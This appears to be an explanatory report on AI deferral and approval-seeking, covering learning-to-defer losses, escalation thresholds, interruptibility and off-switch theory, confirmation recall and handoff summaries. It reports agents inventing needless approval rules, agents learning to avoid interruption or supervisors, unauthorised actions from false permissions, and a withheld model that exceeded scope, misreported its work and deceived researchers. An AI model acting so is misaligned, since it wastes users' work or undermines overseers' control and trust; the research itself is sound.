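(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y],

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The model's mistakes count when it decides, and the person's count when it defers. Putting a constant c in place of the last bracket gives Chow's problem again. Madras and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case.

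The error rate is lowest if the model defers whenever the person's chance of being right on that case, q(x), is at least as high as its own, p(x). If the person's time also counts, the model should defer only when p(x) < q(x) − c/w. This is the earlier rule for fallible helpers, except that q now varies by case.

Suppose a company has two equally common kinds of customer account. Some are its own, and the rest came from a firm it bought, whose rules the records manager never learned. For each account, somebody must decide whether to delete it:

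| | Model is right | Manager is right |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own accounts | 90% | 99% |
| Inherited accounts | 70% | 60% |

If the manager's time costs nothing, the four possible policies have these error rates:

| Which accounts the model hands over | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Inherited accounts only | 25% |
| All | 20.5% |
| Company's own accounts only | 15.5% |

The best policy hands the manager the accounts that are easier for the model, because the manager is even better at those. A rule based only on the model's confidence can't produce this policy, since any threshold high enough to hand over the 90% cases also hands over the 70% cases.

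### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

A developer could train the classifier first, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and then give each decision to whichever of the classifier and the person is more likely to be correct. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data. In their example, the data contain two groups, the person is always right about the larger one, and the classifier can separate labels only with a straight line. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and fails to separate the labels in either. Training it together with the deferral rule means it can leave the larger group to the person and use the line that suits the smaller one.

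Joint training can't minimise the error rate directly. Neural networks learn by adjusting their weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A small step almost never changes which label scores highest or whether the model defers, so the error rate usually stays the same and doesn't indicate which direction to step in. Developers therefore train on a surrogate, a smoother loss that should lead to the same decisions.

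Mozannar and Sontag built their surrogate by adding "defer" to the list of labels. The model gives every label, and "defer", a share of probability, and all the shares add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is

−log P(y) − [m = y] × log P(defer).

The first part of the training objective rewards the model for putting probability on the right label. The second part rewards it for putting probability on "defer", but only if the person got that case right. When the person was wrong, only the first part applies, so the model trains on the case like an ordinary classifier.

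At the minimum, each label's share is its true probability divided by 1 + q, and the share for "defer" is q/(1 + q). Dividing by the same number doesn't change which share is largest, so the model defers exactly when q is at least as high as the probability of the best label. For the company's own accounts, "defer" gets 0.99/1.99 (about 0.50) and the best label gets 0.90/1.99 (about 0.45), so the model hands them over. For inherited accounts, "defer" gets 0.375 and the best label gets 0.44, so the model chooses the label itself.

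A surrogate loss is consistent if whatever minimises it also minimises the true error rate. The proof assumes the model can be any function and uses averages over the true distribution of cases. Consistency therefore rules out a loss that would lead to the wrong decisions even with unlimited data, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions from a small model trained on a few thousand examples.

### Changing how often the model defers

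Developers often want more or fewer deferrals than this loss produces. Mozannar and Sontag let them adjust this with a setting, α, that multiplies the first part of the loss on cases the person got right. When α is below 1, that part of the loss counts less in those cases, and the model defers more. But Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that the loss is consistent only when α is 1.

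The formula shows why. If the person's chance of being right doesn't depend on which label is correct, the model trained with α defers when

q ≥ p × (1 − q + αq).

At α = 1 the bracket equals 1 and the rule is correct. At α = 0.5, the right-hand side for inherited accounts is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is below the manager's 0.6. The model therefore hands over every account, including those it decides more accurately than the manager, and the error rate is 20.5%. At α = 2 it hands over nothing and the error rate is 20%. The effect of α grows with the person's skill, so changing it is different from adding a fixed penalty for using the person's time. If the person recognises some labels better than others, α can also change which label the model ranks highest.

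A developer can change the deferral rate without this problem by adding a penalty for the person's time to the original loss. Mozannar and Sontag give a more general surrogate that is consistent for any such penalties. If the penalty for asking the manager is 5% of the penalty for a mistake, handing over the company's own accounts is still worthwhile, because 0.99 − 0.05 is more than 0.90. At 10% it is not, because 0.99 − 0.10 is less than 0.90.

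### Estimating the person's chance of being right

The cost rule needs actual probabilities for both the model and the person. In the surrogate with an extra label, the estimate of the person's chance is

q = P(defer) / (1 − P(defer)).

This estimate is 1 when P(defer) is 0.5. The model can give "defer" a probability above 0.5, which makes the estimated probability greater than 1.

Verma and Nalisnick tested a model on 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five kinds and 20% of the time on the others. The model's estimate of the probability that the expert was right was above 1 for 39.4% of the photographs. When they capped the estimate at 1, the predicted and actual rates at which the expert was right differed by an average of 7.58 percentage points.

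A model with such estimates can still defer correctly when asking the person carries no penalty, because it only has to know who is more likely to be right. The error matters when asking is penalized. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on some case, the expert is right 75% of the time, and the penalty for using the expert's time is 5% of the penalty for a mistake. The model should decide the case itself, but if it thinks the expert is certain to be right, it compares 0.80 with 0.95 (1 minus the 0.05 penalty) and defers.

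Their fix gives each label its own yes-or-no output and adds a separate output, always between 0 and 1, for whether the expert will be right. The average gap fell to 3.01 points, accuracy was about the same or better, and the new loss is also consistent. However, the labels' probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the method may do worse when data are scarce or some labels are rare.

### When the person's skill changes

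Even a well-calibrated estimate goes out of date if the person gets tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

The best rule compares the model's chance of being right with the person's chance at the moment of the decision. If the records manager's accuracy on the company's own accounts falls from 99% to 88% by late afternoon, a model with 90% accuracy should start making those decisions itself.

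Mou and colleagues built two versions of this. One has a separate deferral output for each position in the sequence of cases, such as the first or the fiftieth of the day. The other feeds the person's recent record of right and wrong decisions into a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case. Both outperformed standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, though for the photographs their accuracy rose and fell as real annotators' did.

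The recurrent version receives the person's results only for cases that it deferred and somebody later checked. Between deferrals, it keeps the last result it received. If it stops deferring after the person makes a run of mistakes, it therefore gets no direct evidence that the person has recovered.

Deferral can also cause the decline in a person's accuracy. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. If the prompts were partly responsible, each one made the later ones less useful, and a fixed c leaves that out. Mou and colleagues mention other work from 2026 that models a person's accuracy as a function of accumulated workload, which could capture this effect.

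### How language models set their own thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models escalate sensibly without being trained to. Using large datasets of recorded human decisions and outcomes, they had the models predict whether guests would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model saw its own answer and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

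Most prompts included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, such as that 91% of applications with a credit score above 700 won approval. By varying this figure, the researchers could measure how escalation changed with accuracy. They fitted a straight line for each model and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, its implicit threshold:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
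|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted escalation rate stays above one half even for predictions that are certain to be right. Some models' actual escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, so a straight line gives only a rough summary.

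None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't state any costs. GPT-5-mini's threshold would suit mistakes that cost about twice as much as the person's time, and Llama 4 Maverick's would suit mistakes that cost about 12 times as much. But a company that replaced one model with another could unintentionally cause far more or far fewer escalations. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger of the two GPT-5 models was less cautious.

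The researchers then left out the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 40% of the time without the figure, for example, they took its estimate to be the stated accuracy at which it had also escalated 40% of the time. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual 78%, but its estimates for particular kinds of case ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method assumes that a model applies the same threshold whether or not it sees an accuracy figure, which may not be true.

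The six models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time on a fifth set of cases, which were moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The accuracy figure made little difference there, so escalation depended on something about the subject as well as on the models' chance of being right.

### Stating the costs and training on them

Next, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating. The right threshold is then 75%. The table shows how often each model made the choice that this threshold requires, with little or no reasoning beforehand and with more:

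| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated, little or no reasoning | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Costs not stated, more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated, more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen's decisions improved only when it was given the costs and could reason about them. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but made it escalate less, so its decisions were no better overall. GPT-5-mini's decisions improved with either the costs or reasoning alone. The claim in the paper's introduction that describing the costs has no effect by itself is true only of Qwen. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

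Training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written examples that follow the same steps each time:

1. Read the accuracy figure in the prompt, say 91%.
2. Subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, 9%.
3. Multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake relative to escalating. If that is 4, the result is 0.36.
4. Escalate if the result is above 1, and otherwise act.

The examples came from three of the four main collections and covered cost ratios from 2 to 50. On new cases, the model always chose correctly in 11 of 12 combinations of collection and wording, and did so 98.3% of the time in the other. It also always chose correctly on the film ratings, which it had not trained on.

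When the prompts left out the accuracy figure, the model's score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. It still followed the steps, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

The lower score is more relevant to agents, which seldom receive a reliable estimate of their chance of being right. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because many of the test questions barely depended on that estimate. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any guess between 75% and 85% leads the model to escalate, which is nearly always correct. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the same guesses lead it to act almost every time, and it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. The training taught the model to apply a threshold but not to estimate its own accuracy.

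These tests also leave out the main idea of learning to defer, which is that the decision to escalate should depend on who would receive the case. They treat the recorded result as the right answer and give every escalation the same penalty, as in Chow's problem, so the person in effect never makes a mistake.

### Handing over partway through

Unlike a classifier, which sees each case once, an agent can hand over a task at any point in its work. Shaikh studied this for a small model that can pass a task to a larger one. If the small model uses the threshold at which handing over and finishing alone have equal loss, errors in its estimated chance of success increase the loss by at most w times the average gap between the estimated and true chances. With w = 100, an average gap of 0.05 adds at most 5 units of loss per decision.

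Good calibration isn't enough to keep that gap small. A model that solves 62% of its tasks could report 62% confidence on every task and be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would be useless for choosing which tasks to hand over.

In a simulation where the small model succeeded on 60% of tasks and the larger one on 90%, Shaikh tested two rules for handing over tasks. A short-sighted rule, which compared only handing over now with finishing alone, handed 62% of tasks to the larger model at the first token and reached 93.4% accuracy. A rule that also accounted for what the next tokens might reveal handed over 40% in total and reached 96.0%. Waiting did little harm in this simulation because nothing the small model wrote took effect until the end. An agent that sends emails or deletes files as it goes can't always wait for more evidence.

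Confident mistakes were the most harmful. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing attempts look exactly like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed to a person also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the system needed more help.

A small test with real models used 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of them and the larger one 80.9%. With a fixed threshold, the small model handed 37% of tasks to the larger one, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and together they solved 74.7%. Deciding only after the small model had finished its answer took about 40% more tokens for the same accuracy. Token counts understate the computation both methods use, because each token from the larger model takes more computation.

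Its estimates improved as it worked. Near the start, they ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 51% of the time, hardly better than chance, and by the end 76% of the time. An early handover therefore saves work but relies on a weaker estimate. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong. The theory treats the helper as equally good at everything, so it overstates what handing over can achieve.

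### Learning to ask without an expert to practise on

The methods described so far all learn from cases where the developer knows how well the helper did. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies training without that information. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 games and simulated robot tasks. An agent first masters a set of training tasks alone. It then faces harder or unfamiliar versions, with an expert program that can take over. At every step, a separate policy decides which of them acts, so the agent can also take back control. Each step the expert takes incurs a penalty.

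The researchers had to choose a policy without access to the expert, so they trained a deliberately weak agent on only a few of the training tasks to stand in for the learner, and used the original agent as its expert. Policies chosen this way did best in 14 of the 19 environments.

The methods included thresholds on the agent's confidence and a detector for unfamiliar situations, and none was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a frequency tuned in the rehearsal, beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Policies trained with access to the real expert and the test tasks did substantially better in 10 of the 19, so the other methods missed better times to ask.

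Those privileged policies usually did better when they could see the situation than when they saw only the agent's internal activity and action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't develop signals of uncertainty that are easy to use. The same could be true of language models trained only to complete tasks, but the agents in YRC-Bench were much smaller networks.

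### How often an agent must ask to stay safe

A tuned policy can still fail badly in an unfamiliar situation. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how many times an agent needs to ask for help if some mistakes are irreparable. At each step, the agent can act or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. They compared the agent's chance of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe, which is its score, with the mentor's chance.

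The first result is that if the share of steps at which the agent asks for help shrinks towards zero over time, then in the worst case the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides situations into many groups, where knowing the right action in one group doesn't help with the others. The agent never asks about most groups, so it has to guess and is often wrong. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up. With a risk of 0.1% at each of 10,000 wrong guesses, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.005%.

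The second result shows when an agent can do better. The mentor's behaviour has to follow a pattern simple enough to learn, and an action that the mentor takes in one situation has to be nearly as good in similar ones. The agent then follows its best guess at the mentor's policy and asks in two circumstances:

- It asks at random from time to time, to improve its guess.
- It asks when its situation is too unlike any in which the mentor took the action it is about to take.

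The extra risk and the share of steps with a question then both fall towards zero.

The rate at which the agent asks for help may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit over a million steps is about 100,000 questions for n = 1 and about 720,000 for n = 10. A better algorithm might need fewer, but this limit doesn't ensure that an agent will rarely ask in a complicated setting.

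An agent can also stay safe without achieving much. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to the agent's reward. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even when some actions can't be undone, and the agent still asks for help less and less often.

Both guarantees are limited by how good the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

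### Where agents break the assumptions

Learning to defer requires both the right answer and the person's decision for each training case, including cases the model would have decided itself. A hospital can collect this data by having doctors read scans whose diagnoses it already knows. Such data is scarcer for agents, because nobody knows what the person would have decided at step 40 of a task that the agent carried out in its own way. Once an agent is in use, the person decides only the cases the agent hands over. If those are the hardest cases, the data will underestimate how well the person would do on the rest.

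The theory for classifiers also treats each decision as separate. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the whole task, for a loss of 100 units. If the agent hands over a step only when its chance of getting it right is below 95%, it will never hand over. Yet it has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake, an expected loss of about 18 units. Having a person check the whole plan would be well worth a loss of 5 units if the check caught every error. Shaikh and Plaut and colleagues consider decisions in sequence, but their helper responds at once whenever the agent asks.

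Real people are often asleep, in a meeting or busy with another agent's question. If the expected cost of the delay is d, the rule for handing over becomes

p < q − (c + d)/w.

For a permanent deletion, with q = 0.97, c = 5 and w = 100, an agent should hand the decision to a person when its confidence is below 92%, if someone can answer immediately. If waiting until morning adds a penalty of 20 units, the threshold falls to 72%. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore ask at 3 p.m., when someone is available, but go ahead at 3 a.m. A deferral rule trained with an expert who always replies at once would treat the two cases alike.

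## Asking for approval before consequential actions

An agent that has established which records count as "old" and written the command to delete them may still need to ask for approval before running it, because the records manager may not want them deleted. Unlike asking for clarification, asking for approval never raises the score of an agent rewarded only for completing the task, because approval adds nothing to the score and refusal blocks the task. Developers who want agents to ask for approval have to change the reward or train the behaviour directly.

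### What a request for approval earns

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 if the person refuses permission. Suppose also that the person approves 80% of requests and each request carries a penalty of λ. Asking then earns 0.8 − λ on average, while acting without permission earns 1. Even if requests carried no penalty and the person always said yes, asking would only earn the same reward.

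A developer can penalise unapproved actions. If a check catches them with probability d and subtracts P each time, acting alone earns 1 − dP. Asking pays only if 0.8 − λ is more than 1 − dP, which means

dP > 0.2 + λ.

With λ = 0.05 and a person who refuses 20% of requests, dP has to exceed 0.25. If the check catches half of all unapproved actions, a penalty just above 0.5 is enough. If it catches one in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than 25 times the reward for the whole task. If the person would refuse half of the requests, dP has to exceed 0.55, so the agent has the least incentive to ask about the actions that people most want to stop.

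GRPO can make a rare penalty even weaker. Suppose the person would approve the action, four attempts ask and four act alone, and the check has a chance d of 0.1 of catching each attempt that acts alone. In 66% of such groups, the check catches none of them, so asking gets an advantage of −1 and acting alone gets +1, even if the penalty for asking is small. When the check catches one attempt, asking gets an advantage of at most +0.38, however large the penalty P for acting alone is. Averaged over all groups, asking gets about −0.5, so training discourages it even when dP is far above the threshold. This result follows from GRPO's formula, not from an experiment.

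The developer can also give credit for handling a refusal well, for example by leaving the records untouched and reporting what remains to be done. If that earns s, the condition becomes

dP > 0.2(1 − s) + λ.

With λ = 0.05, half credit lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.15, and full credit lowers it to 0.05. Too much credit creates the opposite problem. If the agent completes only 70% of the tasks it gets permission for, a refusal worth 0.9 is better for its score than an approval, so it gains by proposing actions that the person is likely to turn down.

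### Agents that learn to avoid being stopped

Researchers studied how interruptions affect learning before language-model agents were common. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although its owner never meant to discourage the trips.

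Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action. Its effect on learning depends on how the algorithm values actions:

- Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, so a forced action doesn't lower its estimate.
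- Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, forced or not, so an interruption lowers the value of whatever led to it.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a simple change. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other and tries every action infinitely often. A permanent deletion breaks the first assumption because the agent cannot return to the situation before it. A larger problem is that safe interruptibility only makes an agent indifferent to interruption, so it has no reason to either avoid or consult the records manager.

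*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, attributes differences in how algorithms respond to interruption to whether they are on-policy, meaning that they learn the value of their own current behaviour. It lists policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dispute that explanation. They built a version of Sarsa that is still on-policy but learns from the action it would have chosen rather than the one it was forced to take, and it ignored interruptions just as Q-learning does. They conclude that an algorithm's response to interruption depends on the exact quantity it optimises.

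In one of their experiments, the reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit, and a supervisor blocked the agent's real-world action if a simulation showed it doing so. Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs:

- Q-learning and the modified Sarsa ignored the supervisor and kept attempting the exploit, so the supervisor kept blocking them.
- Ordinary Sarsa chose a less rewarding version of the task that had no supervisor.
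- Evolution strategies, which consider only the total reward, adapted to the supervisor's check and earned the most.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring agents are preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. But an algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores other changes to its actions. In another test, the agents that left their off switch alone also drank a simulated bottle of whisky that made their later moves partly random.

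These results come from tiny environments, and the convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every action in every situation. GRPO scores whole attempts, so it is closer to the algorithms that respond to overrides. If a refusal ends an attempt with a score of 0, GRPO makes every step of that attempt less likely, including the request for approval.

### When uncertainty makes waiting worthwhile

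An agent can have a reason to wait for approval if it is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide.

Suppose a correct deletion is worth 10 to the company, a wrong one is worth −100, and the agent is 90% sure it has the right records. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the manager blocks the deletion only when it is wrong, waiting for the manager's approval is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the agent is 99% sure, acting is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 9.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person's approval is never worse than acting or doing nothing, and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad.

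The game leaves out the manager's time. If we subtract 5 for the time a request takes, waiting for approval is worth 4 when the agent is 90% sure and 4.9 when it is 99% sure. The agent should then ask in the first case and act in the second, which matches the deferral rule.

Waiting helps only because the person blocks bad actions more often than good ones. If the manager approved 80% of requests at random, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 8.9 = 7.12 to the agent that is 99% sure, less than the 8.9 it would expect from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a fixed chance of approval never makes waiting better than both acting and switching off. An agent rewarded for completion is in the same position even if the manager chooses carefully, because its score is the same whether or not the manager wanted the deletion. To teach an agent when to ask, a simulated approver has to refuse harmful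 actions selectively, and the reward has to reflect the harm they would have done.

People also make mistakes when they approve or refuse. For an agent whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, the gain from waiting, before any charge for the person's time, is

σ² × k − |μ| × C.

Here μ is the value the agent expects and σ² is the variance of its beliefs. C is the chance that the person overrides the agent's best guess, and k measures how strongly the person's approval tracks the action's true value. The second term is what the agent would lose if the overrides were random. Waiting is worthwhile when the agent is unsure and the person judges well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off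 switch.

A developer could encourage an agent to wait for approval by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but the agent's work would be less valuable. In simulations, this loss of value was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose from.

The main objection to the theory is that it relies on the agent having roughly correct beliefs about people. Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that a shutdown button should work even if the designers made serious errors in the rest of the system, and would prefer a small, separately verified module that can override the agent. A permission prompt built into the software around a model is a modest version of this, since it appears whether or not the model would have asked.

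Another difficulty is that the agent may know more than the person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where each side sees only part of the situation. An agent that sees everything the person sees has no incentive to defer. An agent that has read the whole customer database may be close to that position when the manager sees only a one-line request. The paper also proves that giving the person more information can reduce the agent's incentive to wait.

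*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled has reason to see a human veto as an obstacle, but accepts that uncertainty about the goal can give the agent reason to value a veto instead. Training on a completion reward is closer to the settled case, because the completion check defines success and nothing the person says during the task can change that definition.

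### How often agents ask before risky actions

Developers decide which actions need approval and train the model to ask before taking them, rather than wait for it to become uncertain in the right situations. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes this for Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 realistic tasks and found 13 harmful mistakes. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

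OpenAI then tested the finished model on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Its average recall was 92%, so it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. For a later version of Operator, built on the reasoning model o3, OpenAI used training examples designed to teach the model when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives similar figures for three systems:

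| System | Confirmation recall |
|---|---|
| Operator, original version | 90.8% |
| Operator, o3 version | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% |

OpenAI considers the last figure an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. ChatGPT agent asked almost every time before the most serious actions, with recall of 100% for financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. These rates suggest that direct training can overcome the incentive against asking, at least for the kinds of action a developer has listed in advance.

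Recall doesn't measure needless requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI also looked for needless requests when it tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for deceptive behaviour, under the name "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". It had previously found this problem in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

A request for approval also protects users only if they read it. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If the model asks in 92% of the relevant cases, the user would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes it asks about to reach that reduction. Most of Anthropic's paid testers were far less attentive to permission prompts than that, though their tasks were different.

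### One sentence about approval

An agent can also come to believe wrongly that it needs permission. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied this in agents that run out of room for their history. Such an agent writes a handoff summary, the software deletes most of the earlier record, and the agent continues from the summary. If the summary contains an approval rule that nobody made, the agent may follow it.

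Chu gave small open models office and coding tasks, each with a ledger of which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed approval. The system prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval." In the first set of tasks, 64 of the summaries Chu examined contained an invented or overstated restriction. In 46 of those cases, the agent had guessed earlier in its reasoning that the action might need approval.

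Chu then replaced the sentence with one stating that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. The table shows the effect on 60 new kinds of task, with 3,840 runs under each prompt:

| | Vague sentence | Specific sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a needless request for approval | 485 | 178 |
| Runs with a request for a needed approval | 2,205 | 2,199 |
| Runs with an unauthorised action | 244 | 260 |
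| Tasks completed | 2,771 | 2,866 |

Telling the models where approval requirements come from cut needless requests by 63%, while needed ones hardly changed. Unauthorised actions rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. The information helped the models tell which actions needed approval, whereas in Ambig-SWE general encouragement to ask rarely helped models tell when they needed clarification. The effect was strongest in gpt-oss-20b, whose needless requests fell from 192 runs to 18, compared with 293 to 160 for Qwen3-8B.

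The new sentence was accurate in these tasks because the instructions named every approval the agent needed. Many workplaces have unwritten rules, and there the same sentence could stop the agent from asking for approval it needs. Chu didn't test this or try the change on leading commercial models.

Summaries sometimes contained false permissions too. In one case, a person approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary left out the withdrawal. Chu reran 30 cases with false permissions four times each. The agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of the 120 runs with the original summaries, and in 7 after neutral text replaced the false statements. Chu pooled two sets of runs for this comparison after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than the planned test of the prompt.

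### What developers tell agents about checking in

For Operator, OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily the user could reverse them. The agent had to ask for confirmation before making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and it was not allowed to trade stocks. In the cost rule, w reflects both harm and reversibility.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, applies similar reasoning more generally. Models should weigh the burden of asking a question against the harm of a wrong assumption. Agents should also control and report their side effects, and compare any action with doing nothing.

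In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic puts more emphasis on the time that stopping can waste. On long tasks, it wants Claude to find ways to ask someone a question while continuing to work, or to make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It also asks Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

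Both companies therefore want agents to avoid needless interruptions and to take more care when a mistake would be hard to undo. Neither document gives a number for how much delay a given amount of protection is worth. A developer still has to choose that number, at least implicitly, when setting a penalty or grading examples.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's safety standard, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in one evaluation of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and another of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar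 (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model also tried to deceive researchers.

The setback followed a large improvement. OpenAI had built a test of whether a model would exceed its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A reward for completing tasks gives an agent the least reason to respect a limit when the task is impossible, because stopping to report the problem scores 0.

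None of these findings about GPT-6.1 Astra identifies a training reward as the cause. The closest link is that OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to several changes, ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning, so the effect of the grading alone is unknown. Gangwar adds that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Training a model for that could plausibly make it less likely to stop for permission, but testing this would require versions of the model that differ only in their rewards.
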